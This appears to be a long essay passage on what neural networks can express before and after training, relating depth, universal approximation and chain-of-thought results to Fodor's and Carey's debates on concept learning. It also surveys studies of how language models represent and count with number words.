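Random weights are sometimes useful without training. If a hidden unit happens to compute h = ReLU(0.7x₁ − 0.4x₂), the readout −2.5x₁ + x₂ + 5h is exactly exclusive-or, even though the unit doesn't detect anything people would normally name. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, mentions a family of methods that keep their features fixed, sometimes at random values, and train only the readout. Daniely doesn't think these methods can explain the success of deep learning, but they show that a network's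 readout can have more than the raw inputs to work with before the network's features are trained.

Whether h is new in Fodor's sense depends on which system's vocabulary one considers. A mind that already has AND can define h, but the readout can't, because it doesn't have AND. The untrained network has a rectifier that could compute AND with the right weights, but nothing in the network can set those weights when AND would be useful, so gradient descent has to change them from outside.

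### Universal approximation and its limits

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer of units with an S-shaped response can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues extended this result to any continuous response that isn't a polynomial, which includes rectifiers. Cybenko's theorem might seem to show that networks can express everything from the start.

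Mukherjee and Talukdar prove an easy version for functions of one input between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit switches from 0 to 1 at a chosen point, so a weighted sum of such units is a staircase. With enough steps, the staircase stays close to the function everywhere. If the function's slope is never steeper than C, a staircase with C/ε steps (rounded up) stays within ε of it. For a maximum slope of 1 and a maximum error of 0.01, that means 100 units.

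The theorem has several limits:

- It concerns networks of every possible width. Any particular network has a fixed number of units, so its function class leaves some things out.
- The number of units can be enormous. One standard construction divides the input region into small cells and needs roughly one unit per cell. With ten inputs and cells 0.1 wide, that is ten billion units.
- It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them or that the network will do well on new examples.
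- It covers only functions of the inputs, so it doesn't help a network tell apart two objects that look the same in a photograph.

Mukherjee and Talukdar report that ReLU networks with d inputs need layers at least d + 1 units wide to approximate every continuous function, however many layers they have.

A defender of Fodor therefore can't use the theorem to show that a network has every function in advance. Under the theorem, an engineer can keep adding units until the network fits the function, and each added unit can enlarge the class of functions the network can represent. Adding units is more like giving a mind new vocabulary than letting it recombine the vocabulary it has.

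### What depth adds

Two networks can compute the same function with very different numbers of units. The standard example is the tent map, which takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another:

T(x) = 2x if x is at most ½, and 2 − 2x otherwise

The graph of T has two straight pieces, one rising from 0 to 1 and one falling back to 0. Two rectifiers can compute it, since T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) for every x in this range.

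Applying the map to its own output gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. The two tents have four pieces in total. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications produce 512 tents with 1,024 pieces.

A deep network can use two units for each application. A network with one hidden layer has to produce all the pieces at once. Each of its units can bend the graph at only one point, so w units give at most w + 1 pieces.

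| Applications of T | Straight pieces | Units in a deep network | Fewest units with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule behind these numbers. If one function has s pieces and another has t, their sum has at most s + t pieces, but applying one to the output of the other can give s × t pieces. Extra units in a layer add functions together, while extra layers apply functions to each other's outputs.

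Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that a shallow network cannot closely approximate some deep ones unless it is extremely large. For any whole number k, he describes a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs by at least 1/64 on average from every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units. If k is 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units still differs from it by at least that much.

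This result concerns an unusually steep function. After ten applications, the tent map has a slope of 1,024, so changing the input by less than a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. Telgarsky's earlier *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) acknowledges that this steepness can make the benefit of depth disappear in some standard statistical analyses. Telgarsky also showed that depth helps little with arbitrary data. If the labels are random and there are many more examples than weights, then very likely no setting of the weights classifies more than three-quarters of the examples correctly.

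The tent map also doesn't show that training adds expressive power, because engineers choose the depth. Training may not even use that depth. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a way to set up a network by choosing the positions of its tents' peaks instead of its weights. Any choice of positions doubles the number of linear pieces at every layer, which ordinary weights do not guarantee.

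### Learning one layer at a time

Training can also extend a network's practical reach by making the next thing easier to learn. For a long time theorists could prove very little about this for networks with more than three layers, but some recent results cover deep networks.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, study artificial data with a known hierarchy. A label expands into a short string of symbols, each of those symbols expands into another short string, and so on for several levels. The network receives only the final string and has to predict the label without being given the symbols in between.

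Ren and colleagues prove that a deep network can learn this task efficiently, one layer at a time. Two strings that come from the same higher symbol have the same statistical relation to the label, so the lowest layer can learn to treat them alike without being given the symbol. The next layer then receives a shorter string, and the process repeats.

The number of examples a deep network needs grows roughly as mᴸ, where m is the number of strings that can replace each symbol and L is the number of levels. The researchers who introduced this kind of data conjectured that a shallow network needs a number of examples that grows as m to the power sᴸ, where s is the length of each string. Nobody has yet proved this conjecture. With m = 3, s = 2 and L = 4, the two expressions are 81 and about 43 million, though they describe rates of growth, not actual counts. The proof for deep networks assumes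 that engineers know how the symbols are grouped and design the network to match.

Daniely assumes that the training data include labels at every level. For images, these might be "this pixel is red", then "curved line", then "leaf". If each label is a simple function of the simpler ones, a deep network can learn them all efficiently without being told which labels are the simple ones. Some of these functions probably could not be learned from examples of the final label alone. Daniely suggests that people make deep learning possible partly by supplying so many labels. For example, someone teaching a network to recognise cars might also mark the wheels and windows. But his theorem requires every correct label for every training image, and he acknowledges that real images usually come with just one.

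*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) reports a similar advantage for three-layer networks. It describes depth as a filter that reduces the data to fewer and fewer dimensions, so that each layer has an easier problem than the one before. The proof covers layers trained one at a time, but experiments show the same effect when all the layers are trained together.

These results support the idea that features built from features help a network learn. But they don't count against Fodor, because the researchers chose functions that are combinations of simpler functions. The networks gain the ability to find such a combination from a realistic amount of data.

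### Rule and Piantadosi on universal minds

Rule and Piantadosi draw the same distinction for people, between what is possible in principle and what is possible in practice. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too. If so, people already have as much expressive power as any computer can have, and neither learning nor anything else can increase it.

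Rule and Piantadosi claim that a mind can construct and analyse any computation, but they don't prove it. One of their reasons is that Turing modelled his machine on a mathematician working with pencil and paper. Another is that people can learn to use and reason about universal systems, including ordinary programming languages. These reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a universal machine with unlimited tape needs only a short list of rules. A person who runs one on paper may show only that a person with enough paper is universal, which is a weaker claim than theirs.

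Rule and Piantadosi's argument also assumes that concepts are computations. On Fodor's theory of content, a mind might be able to run every possible program and still have no concept of zebras, because nothing in it has the right causal connection to zebras. Rule and Piantadosi take no position on what gives concepts their content, but their conclusion about concepts depends on the answer.

Their argument about limited minds doesn't require universality. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time. At first, it can't express a concept that takes six symbols to state. But it can combine three of the symbols and store the result under a new name, then do the same with the other three. It can then express the concept by combining the two names.

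The gain grows quickly if names can stand for combinations of other names. Five names that each stand for five symbols cover 25 symbols, and another level covers 125. A name such as "dax" adds nothing for a mind with unlimited memory, but a mind that can hold only a few symbols may need it. This kind of learning also avoids the circularity Fodor complained about, because at every step the learner tests a hypothesis she can already state. By the end, she can state one that was too long for her at the beginning.

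Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring how much of a concept a mind already has, rather than asking whether it has the concept. Their measure is the total information in the concept minus the information the mind still needs from outside. Their example is a word processor and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display the text, but only if someone types in nearly all of those bits. One with nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts a chapter, needs only the order of the chapters, which is about 57 bits.

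This measure distinguishes cases that Rey's notion of possession treats alike. The function class of an untrained vision network contains curve detectors, much as a keyboard can produce *The Hobbit*, but most of the information about which weights to use has to come from the training images and is in the network only after training.

### Reusing what one has just learned

The cognitive scientists Bonan Zhao, Christopher Lucas and Neil Bramley tested whether people really do build complex concepts out of ones they have stored. Participants watched a "magic egg", marked with stripes and spots, touch a stick and change its number of segments. They had to work out the rule, which was:

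new segments = stripes × old segments − spots

One group first saw three examples in which only the stripes mattered, then three in which the spots mattered too. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order. The examples stayed on the screen, so by the end both groups could see the same six.

The order of the examples made a large difference. Participants who began with the simple examples predicted about 45% of new cases correctly, compared with 23% for the other group and about 6% for guessing. When they had to write down the rule, 38% of the first group and 6% of the second got it right. Most people who began with the difficult examples invented complicated rules, and half of these people kept their rules or made them more complicated after seeing the simple examples.

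In another condition, the later examples left open whether to subtract the spots before or after multiplying. About a quarter of participants gave the original rule, and only one gave the alternative. This makes sense if people had stored "stripes × segments" as a unit and then subtracted from it. But when the experimenters reversed the order, so that reuse should have favoured the alternative, only five people gave it. Participants may prefer to add or subtract last.

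The researchers explain the results with a program that stores combinations that have worked and then treats them as primitives, whereas the operations in the 2012 counting program stayed the same. But every participant could already multiply and subtract, and the rule is short enough to hold in mind. The experiments are therefore better evidence that reuse helps people find a concept than that the concept was too complex for them to express.

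### What written steps add to a language model

A hidden feature is a little like a stored combination, because the network computes it once and many later units can use it. But a person can keep building new combinations out of old ones, and a network with ten layers can do so only ten times before it produces an output.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can partly get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. Each token a transformer produces becomes part of its input for the next token, so it can start another pass through its layers from a result it has already written. Suppose one pass is enough to apply the tent map once. Starting from 0.3, the model can write 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. After writing ten numbers, it has computed the function with 1,024 pieces while applying the map at most once per pass.

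In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what an idealised transformer can do. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. Most theorists think this rules out some simple tasks, such as tracking the order of five cups through a shuffle of any length, though nobody has proved it. A transformer that can write the new order after every move can do this task easily. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length (no faster than some fixed power of it), the transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

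The theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that real models have them. They also don't show that training increases expressive power, because the same weights can do more when the model is allowed to write intermediate steps. Written steps can also help with training. Ren and colleagues note that one of the main obstacles to learning a hierarchy almost disappears when the learner has access to the intermediate results.

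Comparing transformers with people is awkward for Rule and Piantadosi's argument, because if much of a transformer's formal power comes from the text it writes, much of a mathematician's may come from what she writes on paper.

### Whether limits should count

According to Rule and Piantadosi, Fodor accepted in 1975 that a mind with more memory might be able to express new concepts, but doubted that learning would produce such a change. He set practical limits aside because he thought they had no theoretical interest.

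The doubt about learning seems mistaken, because storing combinations is a way to learn and helps a limited mind express more. His choice of subject is easier to defend. Someone who wants to know which functions a kind of network can compute at all has good reason to ignore the difference between 20 units and 1,023. But an answer that ignores such limits can't show which concepts an actual child can use.

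Fodor's reply also doesn't apply to exclusive-or, because a linear readout of x₁ and x₂ can't compute it, however much memory or time it has. He would have to say instead that the readout is only part of a system, and that the system had the means to compute exclusive-or all along.

In her answer to Rey, Carey argues that the only meaningful question about expressive power concerns manifest concepts, the ones a learner can use now. Even if learning is hypothesis testing, she points out, learners can choose only between hypotheses they can use. So the right way to work out what infants can express is to ask what the primitives and rules of combination available to them could define.

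This standard is stricter than Rule and Piantadosi's in one respect. Carey still counts everything that the available primitives could define, however long the definition, so for her, storing a combination under a name doesn't add expressive power. Only a new primitive or a new rule of combination does. All three agree that people learn new concepts, but only Rule and Piantadosi count the five-symbol mind as an example.

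The exclusive-or network does seem to gain expressive power by Carey's standard. Before training, the readout could use x₁, x₂ and a hidden unit that was only a weighted sum of them, and after training it can use h. A defender of Fodor could count the rectifier as a rule of combination that was available from the start, but the untrained network can't apply it to new material the way a person with AND can join any two concepts. A transformer that writes out its steps comes much closer to this, because it can apply the same operations repeatedly to its own results. Its gains from writing are therefore easier to describe as recombination than its gains from training.

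## Number words in language models compared with the child's count list

Number is Carey's best case for Quinian bootstrapping, and language models also learn number words from text. Researchers have found something like the child's memorised count list in these models and have tested whether small networks can count further than they did in training. They have much less evidence about the steps in between, in which a child learns what the first few words mean and aligns the list with small sets.

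### An ordered list

Each attention layer in a language model has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current token. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that also change what they copy. When such a head reads "Monday", it makes the model more likely to predict "Tuesday", and when it reads "2", it makes "3" more likely.

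They tested heads on eight kinds of list, including numerals up to 200, number words up to "twenty", days, months and letters. A head counted as a successor head if it favoured the correct next item over every other item in the same list for more than half of the test words. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion weights.

One Pythia model represents an item's position in its list separately from which list it belongs to. The researchers combined the position from one word with the list from another, so that "third" and "January" gave "March". This worked for every pair they held back for testing. It also worked for most Roman numerals, which they had not used to find the two parts. The main exceptions were I, V and X, which the model treated as the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet.

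Part of an item's position in its list is represented by ten features, one for each final digit. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32", "twelve", "second" and "February". When the researchers removed the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the one for 7, the successor head promoted "eighth". Edits like this, which move an item later in its list, worked in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits that move an item earlier usually failed, because the heads favour later items for reasons the ten features don't explain. The features also failed to control how the model handles days and letters.

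Successor heads are a good counterpart to a child's knowledge of the order of the count list. "February" does not name a quantity, so a mechanism that treats "February" and "two" alike must respond to order rather than quantity. The model also uses its successor head to continue numbered lists. In each of 64 passages with such lists, that head contributed more than any other to the correct next item.

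In Carey's account, a child learns the count list before its words have any other meaning for her, but a trained model shows only the end result of learning. Gould and colleagues followed the successor heads through training and found no sudden change that all the models shared. They did not test whether the heads form before the model can use number words for quantities. In informal tests, they extracted a position from words that belong to no list, and got 3 from "triangle" and 7 from "week". This suggests that the trained model has connected order with quantity.

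### Adding with dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models add using trigonometry rather than by counting. A model that knew only which number follows which could add 27 and 48 by counting up 48 steps from 27. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

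In these models, a number's representation includes one part that grows steadily with the number and four parts that repeat, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each repeating part places the number a on a circle at an angle of 360° × a/T, where T is the period, and the activations contain the cosine and sine of that angle. The researchers call the whole representation a helix because the steady part stretches the circles into a spiral.

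To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each dial. For 27 + 48:

| Steps in a full turn | Angle of 27 | Angle of 48 | Total, less full turns | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | It is 75 or 175 |

The steady part can then rule out 175. The other three dials are still useful because neighbouring numbers on the 100-step dial are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 75 into 74. On the ten-step dial they are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use dials for accuracy, much as people write decimal digits instead of measuring lengths on a slide rule.

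In GPT-J, attention heads first copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into a numeral. The middle step is the least certain. The model has cosines and sines, not angles, so it might use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

On the ten-step dial, this gives (−0.31 × 0.31) − (−0.95 × −0.95), which is about −1, the cosine of 180°. The researchers could not find this calculation in the model, so they know what goes into the middle layers and what comes out, but not how the layers turn the input into the output.

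The evidence that GPT-J uses the helix is stronger. The researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activations for that number with a helix for the right one. This raised the model's score for the correct answer by 7.2. Pasting in the full original activations raised it by 8.3, and a general-purpose summary the same size as the helix raised it by 6.1. But the general-purpose summary did better than the helix for multiplying by 1.5 and for dividing, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

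*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) later reported similar wave-like number representations in six models from three families when the numbers appear in ordinary sentences, not in sums. But the waves alone are weak evidence of knowledge about numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them even in classical word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Researchers could cleanly read off facts such as a number's remainder after division from only some systems. When they changed the training data so that numbers no longer appeared with their usual neighboring words, the waves remained but these facts became harder to read off.

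A model seems to need text in which people use numbers, not just the numerals themselves, to get a well-organised number system. This is a little like alignment, since it connects number symbols with something else. However, Carey's child aligns two structures that she has learned separately, and nobody has shown that GPT-J first had an ordered list and a separate representation of amounts, and then joined them.

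### Partial meanings and the case of zero

The closest counterpart to a "two"-knower's partial knowledge comes from a robot, not a language model. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) reports that a network with a body learned to count small numbers before larger ones, while networks given only images distinguished all the numbers approximately. The paper compares the robot's progress to the stages children go through.

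A network can learn small numbers first, as children do, simply because it has practised them longer, so this order alone is not enough to support the comparison with children. Gupta and Varma (2023), in *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, trained a small network to give the next number after each number it received. They began with 0 to 19 and added another twenty numbers at regular intervals. The network became most accurate on the smallest numbers, which it had practised longest. A more telling feature of a "two"-knower is that she treats "five" as a number word but not as the name of any particular amount.

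An experiment on zero comes closer to this. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained language models on 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero was never a number to add or subtract, and it was never the answer, but the digit appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. The models therefore had "0" only as a digit in larger numbers, much as the Babylonians had a mark for an empty place in a numeral but did not treat zero as a number.

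The researchers then tested the models on problems involving zero, such as 2 + 6 + 0 and 3 − 3. The largest models they trained themselves, the size of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, failed but improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero. When the researchers held out other digits in a similar way, the models had little trouble with them. Zero may be harder because it is the only digit that leaves a total unchanged when added.

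Zeng and colleagues also tested whether language helps, as Carey and Spelke would expect. They first trained some of the models on ordinary English, after removing mathematical symbols and turning nearly all numerals into words. These models also failed without examples, but they needed only about half as many examples as the others to learn the new number. This is some of the most direct evidence that language helps a network learn a new number. It is less clear what about language helped, because the models had still read a great deal of text about quantities.

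The models' failure without examples is also only weak evidence against Carey's account, because children don't start with zero either. But it is evidence against the idea that a network can work out a symbol's full role from a limited one and practice with other numbers. Today's best models do far harder mathematics, but as Zeng and colleagues point out, they have also trained on large amounts of similar mathematics. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they can go beyond what they have seen.

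### Counting past the training examples

In the last step, the child extends the pattern to larger numbers. The most direct test of this step in a network is whether, having learned to count up to some number, it can count higher. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) takes its definition of counting, which includes this step, from research on children.

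In one study, researchers trained networks to read a row of identical letters and give the running total at each one. The training rows had up to 50 letters, and the test covered totals from 51 to 100. In one version, the networks also learned to recite the numerals from 1 to 100, much like a child whose count list is longer than the range of numbers she understands. Transformers with two and four layers learned to recite the list perfectly but got none of the totals above 50 right.

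Learning the list did not help because a network can recite it just by learning which numeral follows which. In another version, each row began with a number and the network had to count on from there, so after "10" and three letters, the right answer was 13. This let networks train on every numeral up to 100 while counting, although they never counted more than 50 letters at a time.

Most transformers still did poorly, and the results depended heavily on how engineers told the network where each token was. The table shows accuracy on rows of more than 50 letters for four-layer networks, which the researchers trained five times each:

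| Network | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, rotary positions | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Transformer, position as a single number | 83.8% | 30.7% |
| Transformer, learned positions | 51.9% | 26.6% |
| Transformer, sine-wave positions | 48.6% | 36.7% |
| Transformer, no position information | 46.1% | 39.2% |
| RNN | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba | 97.5% | 51.7% |
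| RWKV-v6 | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Even the transformer with rotary positions had not learned to count in general. After training on rows of up to 50, the best run got only 22.1% right in tests on rows of up to 200. When the training rows went up to only 25, this fell to 11.4%.

The last five networks in the table are recurrent, which means they read one item at a time and update a running state. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs. The other three are newer, and engineers simplified their state updates to speed up training. Chang and Bisk think this simplification explains why none of the three passed all the counting tests.

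The recurrent networks' task was easier than the transformers', however. A network that keeps the current total in its state only has to move to the next numeral whenever it reads a letter. Its training had included the step from 80 to 81 many times, so a row of 70 letters required no new steps. The transformers received the starting number and the letters but not their own earlier answers, so they had to compute each total from scratch. A transformer that wrote down each running total could use the recurrent networks' simpler method.

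Children may use the simpler method too. A child who counts a row of toys only needs to remember the last word she said, and many children who have just learned to count don't yet understand what adding one thing does to the number. So the LSTM's perfect score shows that it has a counting procedure that works for longer rows, but not that it represents each numeral as standing for one more than the last.

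The design of a network also affects which number system it learns most easily. Chang and Bisk trained networks to start counting again after every ten letters, much like the looping number systems Rips and his colleagues asked about. Transformers with sine-wave positions, which had done poorly at ordinary counting, reached 100% on longer rows. Those with rotary positions, which had done best at ordinary counting, could not learn the looping system even for short rows. For these networks, part of the answer to Goodman's riddle is the design, which engineers chose before training began. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) gives a more extreme case, in which LSTM-based networks learned to count from a single training example.

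How the numbers are presented to a network also matters. Gupta and Varma trained networks to give the successor of numbers from 0 to 98, leaving out a random fifth of them. A network with a separate input unit for each number learned all its training examples but got none of the omitted ones right, as expected, since a unit that is never active in training never acquires useful weights. A second network received the tens digit and the ones digit separately. It got 93% of its training examples and 24% of the omitted ones right, presumably because what it learned about 38 and 39 could help with 28 and 29. The omitted numbers lay between familiar ones, so the task was easier than going past the end of the list.

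*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports results more favourable to transformers on some tasks. It tested them on patterns in strings of symbols that were longer than the strings used in training. Accuracy was at least 93.8% on every version of a task that depends on counting, and above 96% on every version of one that depends on which symbol is in the majority. It was lower on parity, which depends on whether a count is odd or even, and fell to between 82% and 86% on several versions. The results fit a hypothesis about which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. However, the tasks do not test the use of an ordered list of number words.

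*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that transformers cannot yet go far beyond their training range reliably, even after careful tuning, although recurrent networks apparently can in some cases. Its Sudoku experiments avoid the problem by having the model reason in segments of similar length. The total reasoning can then grow by orders of magnitude without any segment being much longer than those in training.

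### How language models differ from children

These results are hard to compare with Carey's account because language models and children learn number words in such different conditions.

Language models train on text that uses numerals for quantities, in prices, dates, recipes and sports results. A child has to work out what "seven" means from a few years of conversation in which large numbers are rare. A model's training data may mention seven of something millions of times, so the model has little need to infer the meaning of "seven" from its place in a list. Its success with large numbers is therefore weak evidence of bootstrapping, and only experiments that control the training data can show whether it could succeed without those examples.

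No one knows of an equivalent in language models of the infant's early systems for number, either. Gupta and Varma describe several studies that found units tuned to particular numbers of objects in networks trained on photographs. They also mention studies that found signs of a compressed number line in language models, with large numbers closer together than small ones, as in human judgments. This looks like an analog magnitude system, but the models learned it from the same text as the number words, so they did not have it beforehand to help them learn those words. A child has such a system long before she hears "seven", so she can use it to learn the word.

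A language model also has the same objective throughout its main training, which is to predict the next token. Children, by contrast, recite the count list as a game before they use it to answer questions about how many things there are. Carey's account does not require a learner's objective to change, and a language model could still learn the order of the list first because it is easier. But the training text mixes counting rhymes with documents that use numbers for amounts, such as tax returns, from the start, so there is no obvious reason for the model to go through a stage at which it has learned only the list.

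### What would count as bootstrapping

A fairer test would control the model's training text. Researchers could train a language model on text in which "one" to "four" describe sets of things, but larger number words appear only in recitations of the count list. They would save checkpoints and regularly ask the model how many things are in sets of up to ten.

A model's learning would look like bootstrapping if it first learned the order of the list, then learned the small number words one at a time, and then began to use all the larger words correctly at about the same time. A second model that never saw the list would have to fail to learn the larger words. The best evidence would come from a third model trained on a list with "seven" and "eight" swapped. If it called a set of seven things "eight", it must have learned the word's meaning from its place in the list, because nothing else in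 its training could have provided that meaning.

Two results would count against bootstrapping in language models. First, a model might learn the count list and the small numbers but never go further, as happened with Chang and Bisk's transformers. Those networks were small and had not been trained on language, so the same failure in a larger model trained on a lot of ordinary text would be more convincing. Second, a model might learn each larger number only after training on examples of that number used for sets, and learn it just as fast without the list. The list would then play no part in giving the words their meanings.

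A network could also pass the test without giving Carey's account much support. An LSTM that can learn to count from one example hardly needs to align a count list with small sets, because its design already favours adding one at each step. To support her account, researchers would have to find the features for order and for small amounts, and check that blocking the connection between them during training prevented the model from learning the larger numbers.
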